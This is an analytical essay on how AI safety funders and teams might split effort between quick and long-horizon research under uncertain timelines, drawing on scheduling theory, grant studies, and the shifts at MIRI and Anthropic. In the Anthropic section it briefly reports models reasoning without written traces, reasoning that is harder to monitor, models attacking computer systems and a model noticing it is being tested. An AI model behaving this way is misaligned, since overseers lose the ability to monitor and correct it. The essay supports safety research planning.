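The best compromise is to make each project twice as long as the one before. If each project is *a* times as long as the last, the time elapsed can be up to *a*²/(*a* − 1) times the length of the longest finished project. That factor is 4 for doubling and 4.5 whether the projects grow by half each time or triple. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al.) proves that no sequence does better than 4 on a single processor. A team that repeats one-year projects has finished nothing longer than a year after fifteen years, and a team that starts with a fifteen-year project has nothing until the end.

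Several teams can do better. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, proved that for m processors, the best possible factor is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

This is about 2.6 for two teams and 2.1 for three. With two teams, one does runs of 1, 3 and 9 years while the other does runs of about 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6 years. The first team finishes its nine-year run in year 13. By then, a single team that doubles the length of each run has finished nothing longer than a four-year run.

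A planner with a rough forecast can use it without relying on it completely. In *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) adjust the run lengths so that one run ends exactly on the forecast date. With a correct five-year forecast, the team finishes a run of about 2.5 years, and the guarantee of a quarter holds even if the forecast is wrong. No schedule that keeps this guarantee can do better when the forecast is right. But if the deadline comes a week early, the team's longest finished run is only 1.25 years. Aiming for year 4 instead shortens the last run to two years but protects it against a deadline up to a year early. That small loss is worth accepting when forecasts can move by a year in a few months.

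These guarantees concern the length of the longest finished run, which may not reflect its value. They are useful if a four-year project achieves a quarter of what a sixteen-year project would, but a finished four-year project is worth nothing if the theory needs ten years of work before it has any value.

### Packing a knapsack of unknown size

Doubling repeats the same program, but a research team usually has a list of different projects. Ordering them is more like packing a knapsack without knowing its capacity, where the items are projects and the capacity is the time before the deadline. *Packing a Knapsack of Unknown Capacity* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2017) proves that any set of items has an order that achieves at least half the value of the best possible selection, whatever the capacity turns out to be. No method can guarantee more than half in every case.

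Their packer can discard an item that does not fit and try the next one. A research team can't, because it learns that a project does not fit only when the deadline arrives. Megow and Mestre (2013), in *Instance-Sensitive Robustness Guarantees for Sequencing with Unknown Packing and Covering Constraints*, study the harder problem in which packing stops at the first item that does not fit. In that problem, no order can guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible value, as the one-year project worth 1 unit and the ten-year project worth 10 show. If the team does the short project first and the deadline comes after ten and a half years, it has 1 unit instead of 10. If it does the long one first and the deadline comes after nine years, it has nothing instead of 1. The first loss grows without limit as the long project becomes longer and more valuable.

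Disser and colleagues report from later work that the guarantee of half holds again if every item would fit into the knapsack on its own. For research, this means that the deadline must leave enough time for the longest project on the list. A planner who is sure of at least six more years can therefore get a guarantee for projects of up to six years, but not for a ten-year project.

Disser and colleagues mostly rank items by value per unit of size, but they move an item forward if it is worth more than the combined value of all items that are no larger and have a higher value per unit. Suppose a team has two one-year projects worth 2 each and a six-year project worth 11. The short projects are worth slightly more per year. But if the team does them first and the deadline comes after seven and a half years, it gets a total value of only 4, whereas starting with the long project would have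 given it 13. If the deadline is certain to be at least six years away, the long project should go first.

Megow (2015), in *Robustness and Approximation for Universal Sequencing*, gives a seemingly stronger guarantee, but it is useful only if the team is likely to finish most of its list. A single order can keep the loss from delay within four times the minimum for every loss function that never decreases with time, including the expected value lost to the deadline under any forecast. In the example at the start of this section, even the better order loses about 8 of the 11 units on average, so the guarantee would allow a loss of about 32 units, more than the total at stake.

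### A ladder of research projects

In research, the doubling schedule becomes a series of projects, each about twice as long as the last and each producing something other people can use. For the theory of whether an agent's goals survive as it learns and builds successors, the series might look like this.

| Length | Ends in year | Usable result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | A test of whether further training has changed a current model's goals |
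| 2 years | 3 | A measure of such changes that works on several kinds of model |
| 4 years | 7 | A theory that predicts which training methods preserve goals |
| 8 years | 15 | A rule for building successor systems that keep the original goals |

If the deadline comes in year 6, the team will have finished a test and a measure. If it had begun with the eight-year project, it would have only notes. The ladder also keeps long projects from being postponed indefinitely, because after three years of short projects the next one has to be a four-year project, even if the deadline still seems five years away.

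This protection can reduce expected value. Under the five-year memoryless deadline, the ladder has an expected value of 4.9 if a project's value is proportional to its length, against 6.7 for an endless series of one-year projects. If each doubling of length triples the value, the ladder is worth 10.8, but a planner who fully trusted the forecast would do better by starting with eight-year projects, which would be worth 13.3. The ladder is therefore best for a planner who doubts the forecast and expects longer projects to achieve more per year.

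A computer program can stop exactly on time, but research often overruns. If every project takes twice as long as planned, the project planned for eight years ends in year 30. Just before then, the longest finished project is the one planned for four years. The team can limit overruns by fixing each project's end date and narrowing its question when work runs late, though half a proof may be useless.

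Research projects also help one another, which usually favors the ladder. Bernstein and colleagues mention that some programs can save information from one run to speed up the next. If all the work on each project counts toward the next, the team finishes the eight-year project in year 8 instead of year 15, and the guarantee rises from a quarter to a half.

But the scoring rule treats projects as independent, so it can put a useful first step last. Suppose a ten-year project is worth 25, and a one-year software tool is worth only 0.2 by itself but would shorten the long project to eight years. The rule puts the long project first because it scores 8.3 and the tool scores 1.3. Building the tool first is better, with an expected value of 7.4 instead of 6.3. Planners should score a project together with any tools that would speed it up.

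The guarantee for several teams also assumes that any team can do any run, as interchangeable processors could, but a group that builds monitors may be unable to take over a mathematical theory. Differences in skill can also change the best order for a single team. If a group of theorists needs two years to do a one-year monitoring project, the monitor's score for them falls from 6.7 to 3.1, slightly below the ten-year theory's 3.3. The theorists should then start with the theory, while engineers who can do both projects on schedule should start with the monitor.

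## Calculating the shares of a research portfolio

A single team has to decide which projects to do first, but a field with many teams can do short and long projects at the same time. The field has to decide how many people should work on each kind.

### A model with 100 researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and each does only short-horizon or only long-horizon work until the deadline. The numbers are illustrative and depend on three assumptions.

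- A researcher doing short-horizon work produces one unit of usable results a year. Each unit then loses 30% of its usefulness every year, because tests and monitors built for one model fit the next one less well.
- Long-horizon work is worth nothing unless the deadline is more than ten years away. If it is, all ten years of effort count in full.
- Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so the value of each is the square root of the amount. Four times as much work is worth twice as much.

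If S people do short-horizon work, L people do long-horizon work, and the deadline comes at the end of year T, then

value = √(S × (1 − 0.7^T) / 0.3) + √(10L)

where the second term counts only if T is more than 10. After three years, for example, each short-horizon researcher has 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 usable units. A hundred of them have 219 units, worth √219 = 14.8, and eighty have 175, worth 13.2.

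| Deadline | 20 people on long-horizon work | Nobody on long-horizon work |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Year 8 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| Year 15 | 16.3 + 14.1 = 30.4 | 18.2 |

The last column hardly grows after year 8. A researcher's usable stock cannot exceed 3.3 units, because at that level a year of decay cancels a year of new work. A field that does only short-horizon work therefore gains little from a late deadline.

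The 20% share loses 1.87 if the deadline comes at year 8 and gains 12.2 if it comes at year 15. It is worth having if the chance that the deadline is more than ten years away exceeds 1.87 / (1.87 + 12.2), or about 13%. If the early deadline is year 3 instead of year 8, the loss is smaller and an 11% chance is enough.

### The best share for each forecast

A planner can choose any share, not just 20% or nothing. Let x be the long-horizon share, *a* the expected value of short-horizon work if all 100 people did it, and *b* the expected value of long-horizon work if all 100 did that. The expected value of the portfolio is

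a√(1 − x) + b√x

which is highest when x = b² / (a² + b²).

For a memoryless deadline with a median of five years, the planner finds *a* by averaging the value of short-horizon work over all possible deadline years, which gives 15.8. The chance of more than ten years is 25%, so *b* is 0.25 × √1,000 = 7.9. The best share is then 62.5 / (248.4 + 62.5), or 20%.

| Deadline forecast | Chance of more than 10 years | *a* | *b* | Best long-horizon share |
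|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, median 3 years | 10% | 14.7 | 3.1 | 4% |
| Memoryless, median 5 years | 25% | 15.8 | 7.9 | 20% |
| Memoryless, median 10 years | 50% | 16.8 | 15.8 | 47% |
| Even mixture of 3 and 10 years | 30% | 15.8 | 9.5 | 27% |

The mixture has a median of 5.2 years, almost the same as the second forecast's, but it calls for a third more long-horizon work because more of its probability lies beyond year ten. A planner therefore can't calculate the share from the median alone.

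The long-horizon share doesn't need to match the table exactly. Under the five-year forecast, any share between 10% and 30% achieves at least 99% of the best possible value, while doing no long-horizon work loses 11% of that value. If a planner chooses 20% and the three-year or ten-year forecast proves right instead, the loss is only 3% or 4%. Choosing no long-horizon work loses 27% if the ten-year forecast is right, and choosing 47% loses 14% if the three-year forecast is right.

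### Where the 2026 forecasters would come out

The next table applies the same method to forecasts made or discussed in 2026. It treats each forecaster's milestone as the deadline, so the shares should be higher if people could still direct useful research for some years after the milestone.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival after 2036 | Best long-horizon share |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of arrival in 2027, with a 10% tail | 10% | 5% |
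| Even odds of arrival in 2027, with a 20% tail | 20% | 18% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 24% | 19% |
| The earlier mixture of three forecasters with a tail | 46% | 44% |
| Ord, March 2026 | slightly over 50% | about 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | at least 60% | more than 50% |

The first two rows try to represent the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 but did not give, in the same forecast, a probability of it arriving after 2036. The rows spread the remaining probability evenly over years two to ten. With a 10% tail, the best share is about 5% if the chance for 2027 is 35% and about 6% if it is 65%. The size of the tail affects the best share far more than the chance for 2027 does, although forecasters argue mostly about the chance for 2027.

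Their dates also assume no deliberate slowdown. A planner who accepts their view of the technology but sees a 10% chance of a slowdown lasting past 2036 already has the tail in the first row. Someone who expects AI research to be automated next year could therefore still want a few people on ten-year projects.

The rows for Ord and Kokotajlo predate METR's study of Anthropic. The expert panel's forecast is about when people will agree that AGI exists, which could happen well after the deadline.

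### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and recalculates the best share under the three memoryless forecasts.

| Assumption | Median 3 years | Median 5 years | Median 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4% | 20% | 47% |
| Leverage halves if the deadline falls after year 10 | 1% | 8% | 29% |
| A handoff to AI works half the time | 22% | 41% | 58% |
| Long-horizon work needs at least 20 people | 0% | 20% | 47% |
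| Short-horizon work never goes out of date | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| Finished long-horizon work is worth half as much | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Finished long-horizon work is worth twice as much | 15% | 50% | 78% |

As with the break-even multiples, lower leverage after year ten hurts long-horizon work most. The handoff row uses the earlier example of a team that can hand over after three years. Under the five-year forecast, a 50% chance that the handoff works doubles the best share. If the handoff were certain to work, the best share would be 57%.

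Changing the forecast has the largest effect on the calculated share, which ranges from 4% to 47% in the original model. With the five-year forecast held fixed, doubling the worth of finished long-horizon work has the largest effect, followed by the handoff. Under the ten-year forecast, whether short-horizon work lasts matters almost as much. The model assumes that a researcher-year of successful theory counts for as much as a researcher-year of fresh tests. This assumption is easy to overlook, but it is a guess, because nobody knows how much a finished theory of alignment would be worth. A funder can find out fairly easily how quickly short-horizon work goes out of date by checking how many of last year's tests and monitors anyone still uses.

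The square root also overstates the value of small long-horizon programs. Under the five-year forecast, moving the first person to long-horizon work adds 0.79 to the expected value and subtracts only 0.08, so the gain appears to be about ten times the loss. But one person working alone for ten years may produce nothing usable. If a useful program needs at least ten people, a planner with the three-year forecast should fund ten rather than the four in the table. If it needs more than 16, the planner should fund none, because moving that many people from short-horizon work would lose more expected value than the small chance of long-horizon success would add.

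Choosing a somewhat wrong share loses little in this model, partly because of the square root. The model also omits projects that take two to five years, which could draw people from both groups. A planner should therefore treat 20% as a rough guide, which suggests that the right share is well above 2% and well below 60%.

### Two tests for a plan

Mowshowitz's two tests can be applied without a model. A plan should not need time beyond 2027, and it should have a fallback if the crucial events come later. He justifies the second test by noting that past measurements are noisy and that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date a great deal. This reasoning applies to any forecast of accelerating progress.

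A field with all 100 people on ten-year theories fails the first test, and a field with all 100 on tests and monitors fails the second. In the model, a field with no long-horizon work is worth 17.7 if the deadline comes at year 8 and 18.2 if it comes at year 15, so the seven extra years add almost nothing. A field with 20 people on long-horizon work is worth 15.9 with the earlier deadline and nearly twice as much, 30.4, with the later one.

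Passing the first test means having something useful ready by the end of 2027, which may still be far from enough. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that soon, and he concludes that people need more time. A funder who agrees may want to pay for both research and work on slowing AI development, but the 100-researcher model does not cover the latter.

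The tests should apply to the whole field rather than to each team. A team working on a ten-year theory fails the first test, and a team that builds monitors for this year's models may fail the second. If every team had to pass both, the theorists would drop the parts of their work that take longest, and the engineers would spend time on long-term plans they are not well placed to carry out.

### Why individuals should specialize

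The best split for a field is a poor guide to how one researcher should divide their time. Suppose 20 of the 100 researchers are theorists, who are better at long-horizon work, and 80 are engineers, who are better at short-horizon work. Each group is half as productive at the other's work. If everyone gives a fifth of their time to long-horizon work, the field gets the equivalent of 12 full-time specialists on it and 72 on short-horizon work. If everyone specializes, the field gets 20 and 80.

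| Deadline | Everyone splits their time | Everyone specializes |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Year 8 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Year 15 | 26.4 | 30.4 |

Specializing is better no matter when the deadline comes, so the researchers can prefer it without agreeing on a forecast. The comparison leaves out the time people lose by switching between subjects, and counting it would increase the advantage of specializing.

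Delaney recommends specialization even among people who hold the same forecast. People who work at leading AI developers or in important government posts should concentrate on very early deadlines, because they can influence a decision next month. High school students should concentrate on later ones, because they can do little before 2028 but could be very useful by 2036. Forethought's note on leverage gives a similar example from politics. Helping a candidate win a junior office is worth more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045, because by then the candidate may have risen to a more powerful one.

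Delaney also suggests perhaps planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that the deadline has already arrived, because the reasons to focus on early deadlines seem a bit stronger. With the five-year memoryless forecast, that date is only 2.6 years away. If the whole field planned for it alone, no ten-year project would start. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all possible dates, as the model does.

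Delaney notes that it is easier to move people from short-horizon to long-horizon work than the reverse. That is a good reason to start people who could do either on short-horizon work, but a weaker reason to leave the long-horizon group empty, since nobody can rush serial work at the end.

Specialization explains some of the recent moves toward short-horizon work. Smith and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses problems by comparative advantage, meaning what it can do better than others. Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates misbehavior by the company's own models, which outsiders would struggle to do equally well. Both teams may be right to leave long-horizon research to others, provided that others do it. If every team leaves it for the same reason, long-horizon research's share of the field's work will fall to zero, even though no one chose that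 outcome.

A funder also has to consider what everyone else is doing, rather than copy the ideal split for the whole field within its own small budget. Suppose a funder pays ten of the 100 researchers and thinks 20 of the 100 should do long-horizon work. If only two of the other 90 do it, all ten of the funder's researchers should do it too. If 25 of the other 90 already do it, the funder should pay only for short-horizon work.

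### What is known about the current split

Nobody seems to have measured how the field divides its people or money by how soon the work is expected to be useful, though Delaney writes that such an analysis would be interesting. Impressions of the split conflict. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk lean too far toward early deadlines, while Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organization Rethink Priorities, concludes that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away.

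Dickens and Ord may disagree partly because they have different work in mind. Dickens focused on political advocacy, which he thinks can get results quickly. He considers most policy research slow by comparison, since a field might need 10 to 20 years of reports before its experts agree on what governments should do. Ord compared the same community's work with slower activities, such as writing books and founding fields. Neither counted projects by their expected time to results.

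*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) comes closest to a count. It lists 67 active organizations with about 604 full-time staff in technical AI safety, but sorts them by subject rather than by horizon. Groups in agent foundations, theoretical research and provably safe AI have 13 people between them, or 2% of the total. Interpretability groups have another 122, and counting them as long-horizon too would raise the long-horizon share to 22%.

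This range is too wide to be very informative. In the model, a 2% share would suit a memoryless deadline with a median of about two and a half years, while a 22% share would suit one with a median slightly over five years. The upper figure is probably too high for late 2026, because it includes all 40 people listed for Anthropic, whose interpretability team now mostly wants results within 18 months. The lower figure leaves out anyone who trains students or works on theory inside a group with another label. The staff numbers come from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and their author calls each final estimate "an intuitive guess". One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed.

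The active groups in those theoretical subjects have between one and five people each. If a ten-year theory needs twenty people working closely together, none of these groups is large enough, and a funder might have to combine several or recruit from outside the field.

*A genealogy of AI safety* traces a longer history through 323 events, such as new organizations, grants and papers. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations and forecasting, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This fits a move toward practical work, but the first percentage comes from only nine events, and the dataset covers recent years in much more detail. The whole field has also grown, so the category's share could fall even if no fewer people were doing the work.

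Spending figures have a similar gap. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The totals combine work that may help within months with field-building, which can take a decade to produce results. A fifth of $1 billion would fund more than 300 small research teams for a year at $600,000 each, far more than the existing theory groups could staff. The long-horizon share of money could therefore rise quickly with little change in the share of people.

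Funders could get a much better figure by asking every grantee when it expects someone to first use its results and how many people are working toward that date. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table with types of work in the rows, possible timelines in the columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. If funders put the current number of people beside each estimate, they could see which valuable work almost nobody is doing.

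## Keeping long projects funded through repeated reviews

A funder who reserves a share for long-horizon work still has to defend it at every later review. Suppose a field starts with 20 people on ten-year projects, and a tenth of those still on them are moved to more urgent work at each yearly review. After five years 12 are left, and after ten years 7. Each move may have a good reason, such as a new kind of attack that needs study, so long-horizon work can gradually disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

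Reviews also make long projects less attractive at the outset. Under the memoryless deadline with a median of five years, a ten-year project has a 25% chance of finishing in time. If each of nine yearly reviews has a 10% chance of cancelling it even though nothing is wrong, that chance falls to just under 10%. The project then has to be 9 times as good as a one-year project, instead of 3.5 times. With a single such review at year five, it has to be 3.9 times as good.

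### Planning over a window that keeps moving

Control engineers know this problem from receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, which many refineries and chemical plants use. The controller plans the best settings for a fixed period ahead, perhaps an hour, but applies only the first few minutes of that plan. Then it takes new measurements and plans another full hour. Frequent replanning corrects for surprises, but each plan leaves out whatever happens after the hour ends.

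For example, suppose the operator of a hydroelectric dam plans a week ahead and counts only that week's revenue. Water left in the reservoir at the end of the week has no value in the calculation, so the best plan leaves none. The operator makes a new plan every morning, but no plan includes a reason to save water for the dry season.

A funder who plans three years ahead never pays for the first half of a six-year project, because a project that is only half finished after three years has no value to that funder.

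Engineers have three main fixes. They can lengthen the window, so the dam's operator could plan for the whole season. They can add a value for the state of the system at the window's end, so the operator could assign a value to the remaining water. Or they can require the system to end each window in an acceptable state, so the operator could set a minimum water level.

The second repair lets a funder keep a three-year window and still value a ten-year project correctly. After three years, the project would need seven more and have a 38% chance of finishing in time, so the funder should count it at 38% of its full value. The chance of getting through the first three years is 66%. Multiplying the two gives 25%, the same result as a calculation over all ten years.

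A funder can also set an end value too high. A half-finished theory is worth little if the next reviewer will cancel it, so the funder has to ask who will pay for the second half. A minimum long-horizon share, like the minimum water level, is cruder than an end value but easier to enforce, because nobody has to estimate what an unfinished theory is worth.

### What five years of work change

A ten-year project that has run on schedule for five years needs only five more, and its chance of finishing before the deadline has risen from 25% to 50%. If the forecast has not changed, a funder who accepted a 25% chance cannot consistently cancel the project for lack of time. The funder needs another reason, such as evidence that the theory is less promising than it seemed or that the team has something much better to do.

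This is different from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a project because they have spent so much on it. The five years matter only because they have reduced the remaining work. If the team now expects to need ten more years, the chance is back to 25% and the project has no advantage over a new one. Reviewers should therefore ask how much work is left and give little weight to how much the team has done.

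The table uses the earlier method for ordering one team's projects. It shows the value a project needs in order to come before one-year projects worth 1 each.

| Years of work left | Median deadline 5 years | Median 3 years | Median 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 35 | 1,023 |
| 8 | 14 | 21 | 255 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 31 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3 |

Under the five-year forecast, a ten-year project worth 20 is barely worth starting. By the halfway point, it would be worth finishing even if its value had fallen by almost two-thirds. If its value had not fallen, it would still be worth finishing unless the median deadline was less than about 1.3 years away. A shorter forecast is a strong reason to refuse new long projects but a much weaker reason to cancel those near completion, so a reviewer who cuts both equally will waste a lot of work.

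### Why organizations drift toward quick results

James March described in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) how organizations that adjust their behavior to the results they see move toward what they already do, even when this harms them later. Improving existing work brings results soon and fairly reliably, while trying something new takes longer and often fails.

March also simulated 50 people who learned about 30 facts from their organization's shared beliefs, while the organization learned from the people who knew more than it did. When people adopted the shared beliefs quickly, they agreed sooner but ended up knowing less, because correct minority opinions disappeared before the organization could learn from them.

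In *The Myopia of Learning* (1993), Daniel Levinthal and March added that success reinforces itself. A team that builds monitors gets better at building them, so building another looks like an even better use of its time. They also described the opposite trap, in which an organization drops each new idea before learning to use it, tries another, and fails again. A field that replaces its theoretical agenda every two years could spend a great deal on long-horizon work and never finish any. Both papers are mainly theoretical, so they explain why drift happens but not how large it is.

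*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared 201 groups of cancer patients, defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. A company usually has to show that a new drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time if most of them survive for years anyway. In one pair of prostate cancer trials, a private company paid for the trial for advanced cancer, which took 3 years, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the trial for early cancer, which took 18.

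Between 1973 and 2011, cancers had 8.7% fewer clinical trials for each additional ten percentage points of five-year survival. Researchers ran more than 17,000 trials for cancers that had come back after treatment but fewer than 500 to prevent cancer.

The wait for survival results seems to discourage research in itself, apart from any lack of scientific opportunities in early cancers. To separate the two explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers, where regulators often accept measurements of blood and bone marrow in place of survival. These cancers had 112% more trials than others with the same survival rate, and among them, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials.

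Public funders also ran fewer of the slow trials, which is partly reasonable because patients benefit from them later. But the drop was steeper among private companies. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays.

They cannot tell how much of this comes from impatience and how much from patents, which usually run from the date of invention and so give slow drugs fewer years of protected sales. Alignment theorists rarely depend on patents, so the effect may differ in size for them. Blood cancer trials suggest a remedy that could work for alignment too: finding an early measurement that predicts the final result. All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on such measurements or on publicly funded trials. For a theory of alignment, the closest equivalent may be a correct prediction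 about small trained models, though nobody yet knows how well that would predict success with advanced ones.

### Longer and more forgiving grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and had strong evidence that it worked within four years. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

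*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tests whether the terms of a grant affect what scientists attempt. A typical NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a specific project, and was hard to renew after failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, usually appointed scientists for five years, let them change projects, and gave them detailed feedback. If it ended an appointment, it kept paying for two more years while the scientist looked for other support.

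"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" compares 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, giving more weight to winners who resembled the HHMI group. In the paper's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and roughly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This suggests they took more risks, rather than just being better scientists.

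The HHMI group pulled ahead only four to five years after appointment. For the first three years, the two groups' output was about the same. A funder who reviewed the program after three years would have found no benefit and might have closed it.

The comparison is limited because HHMI did not choose scientists at random and gave them generous budgets. HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists did. It is also unclear whether longer grants would help less exceptional researchers, or which of the program's features mattered most.

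Azoulay and colleagues draw on a theory by one of them, Gustavo Manso, in which a funder encourages exploration by promising not to drop people after poor early results, even if dropping them would look efficient at that point. This seems to conflict with staged funding, which is valuable mostly because it stops bad projects early. HHMI supported people rather than projects, which suggests a way to combine the two approaches. A funder can end an agenda that fails its test and keep paying the researchers while they choose another. The researchers then have less reason to hide a bad result or pick a question so safe that it cannot fail.

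### MIRI's retreat from theory

MIRI moved away from theoretical research over several years. In 2017 it shifted its main effort from Agent Foundations to new engineering-heavy projects. By December 2020, its leaders thought the new projects had "largely failed". They continued to support both programs on a smaller scale while looking for better plans, and in 2023 they put policy and communications first.

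Malo Bourgon gives two main reasons for the last change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the release of GPT-4 had made some of its staff even more pessimistic. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon planned to continue some research but doubted it would succeed without extra time gained through policy. One colleague disagreed in a note added to his post, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

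MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the process leading to the decision, along with applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had not yet found new funding. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that it still supported some alignment research but considered a catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended work on frontier AI.

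One test for whether a decision like this is the rolling-horizon trap is whether the same people would have made it knowing that the deadline was fifteen years away. MIRI's decision depended partly on time, since Bourgon would have had weaker doubts about research if more time remained. Yet MIRI's own forecasts allowed for a long wait. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers expected AGI in a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. If the deadline is memoryless with a median of nine years, there is a 46% chance that it is more than ten years away. In the earlier model of 100 researchers, the best long-horizon share would then be above 40%.

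That model describes a whole field, so a single organization like MIRI could reasonably do something that few others were doing. MIRI also had good reasons besides the forecast to put policy first. Bourgon thought that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress on the central difficulties, and that new opportunities in policy had appeared.

They are weaker reasons to close the theory team completely. The effort that MIRI's leaders called a failure was mainly the engineering program from 2017, and people disagree about how well Agent Foundations did. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that, in their personal view, the team had clearly been worthwhile and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. If MIRI's policy work delays advanced AI, somebody will need to do the slow research, and a small group of experienced theorists would be very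 useful. The change of priorities therefore looks like a response to evidence, but ending the team looks closer to the trap.

### The change at Anthropic

Lindsey announced on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic's interpretability team now favors work that should help within 18 months, though its priorities had been shifting over the previous year. The team previously aimed to break neural networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

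Most of Lindsey's reasons would still apply if the deadline were far away. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. When a model attacks a real computer system, investigators often need to know what it was "thinking", which is a natural question for this team. It has also proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but easier to translate its internal activity into text.

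The first two reasons raise the value of short-horizon work, and the last lowers the expected value of the long agenda. Together they make a good case for the change, and a better one than the forecast alone. They do not show that the old agenda was a mistake or that nobody should continue it.

The greater risk is to the field as a whole. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, a member of that team, began a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a case that had influenced him, Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. A quick success at one company had helped persuade a team at another. Both teams may have judged correctly, but funders should check who is still working on the questions they left.

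If Anthropic's team plans only 18 months ahead in 2028 and again in 2030, it will never return to the long agenda, even if new tools have made that agenda much more promising. The team could avoid this by setting a date now to reconsider the agenda and listing the results that would justify a return.

### Safeguards and how they fail

The most direct safeguard is a minimum long-horizon share that stays in place for several years. In the model of 100 researchers, a 10% minimum reduces the field's results by only about 5% if no long project ever pays off. If the median deadline is three or five years away, the 10% minimum comes within about 1% of the best possible value. With a ten-year median, it falls 9% short, compared with 27% if no one does long-horizon work. But the model overstates what small programs can achieve, so a field whose projects need at least 20 people should protect 20 long-horizon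 researchers.

Managers can get around a minimum share for long-horizon work by relabeling projects. A group under pressure to build monitors, for example, may rename its work "foundations of monitoring" so that it counts. Funders can make this harder by classifying each project by the date when its team expects someone to first use the result. A minimum may also become a maximum, because reviewers who have met the 10% feel free to refuse any more long-horizon work. Reviewers should therefore record the share they think best alongside the minimum.

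Grants that last longer than the review cycle protect individual teams. A five-year grant lets a funder review its portfolio every year without reconsidering every project. If a grant is cancelled, two more years of pay, as at HHMI, give people time to find other work. But long grants can tie money to a team that has stopped making progress. They also depend on the funder staying solvent, as researchers who relied on FTX's money discovered. And a ten-year project with two five-year grants still faces a renewal at the halfway point, when stopping is most wasteful. The reviewers at that renewal should see the original forecast and compare the work left with the time they now expect to have.

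Funders can also write down in advance which results would lead them to cut or expand a project. For example, a funder supporting theoretical work on whether an agent's goals survive as it learns might stop if the team's definition still misclassifies simple solved cases after two years. It might double the staff if the theory correctly predicts how further training changes three small models. Written criteria make it harder for the funder to invent a reason for a cut when a more fashionable project appears.

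Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains a public example of a dated goal. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that would match all the participants in its bug bounty program. It stated moderate confidence and explained how it would measure success. It recorded the goal as complete on October 6 and kept the original wording in an archive.

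Precise goals are easiest to write for work that takes less than a year. If funders demand the same precision from a ten-year theory project, researchers may choose questions that are easy to measure instead of the ones that matter. A funding condition can also become obsolete as AI changes. Reviewers should be able to revise it, but they should keep the old version and explain the change, as Anthropic does with its goals.

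Giving long projects their own reviewers can keep them from being compared directly with whatever is urgent that month. But the field is small, and the few theorists who understand an agenda may renew everything if they are friends or collaborators of the people they judge. The panel therefore needs some outsiders, such as mathematicians who can check whether a theorem is new and engineers who would have to use the result.

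The last safeguard is a record of rejected long projects. Suppose a funder refuses a six-year project in December 2026 because it estimates only a 20% chance that there will be enough time to finish. The record should give that probability, any other reasons for the refusal, and the date the project would have finished, December 2032. At each later review, the funder can see which rejected projects would have been half done by then.

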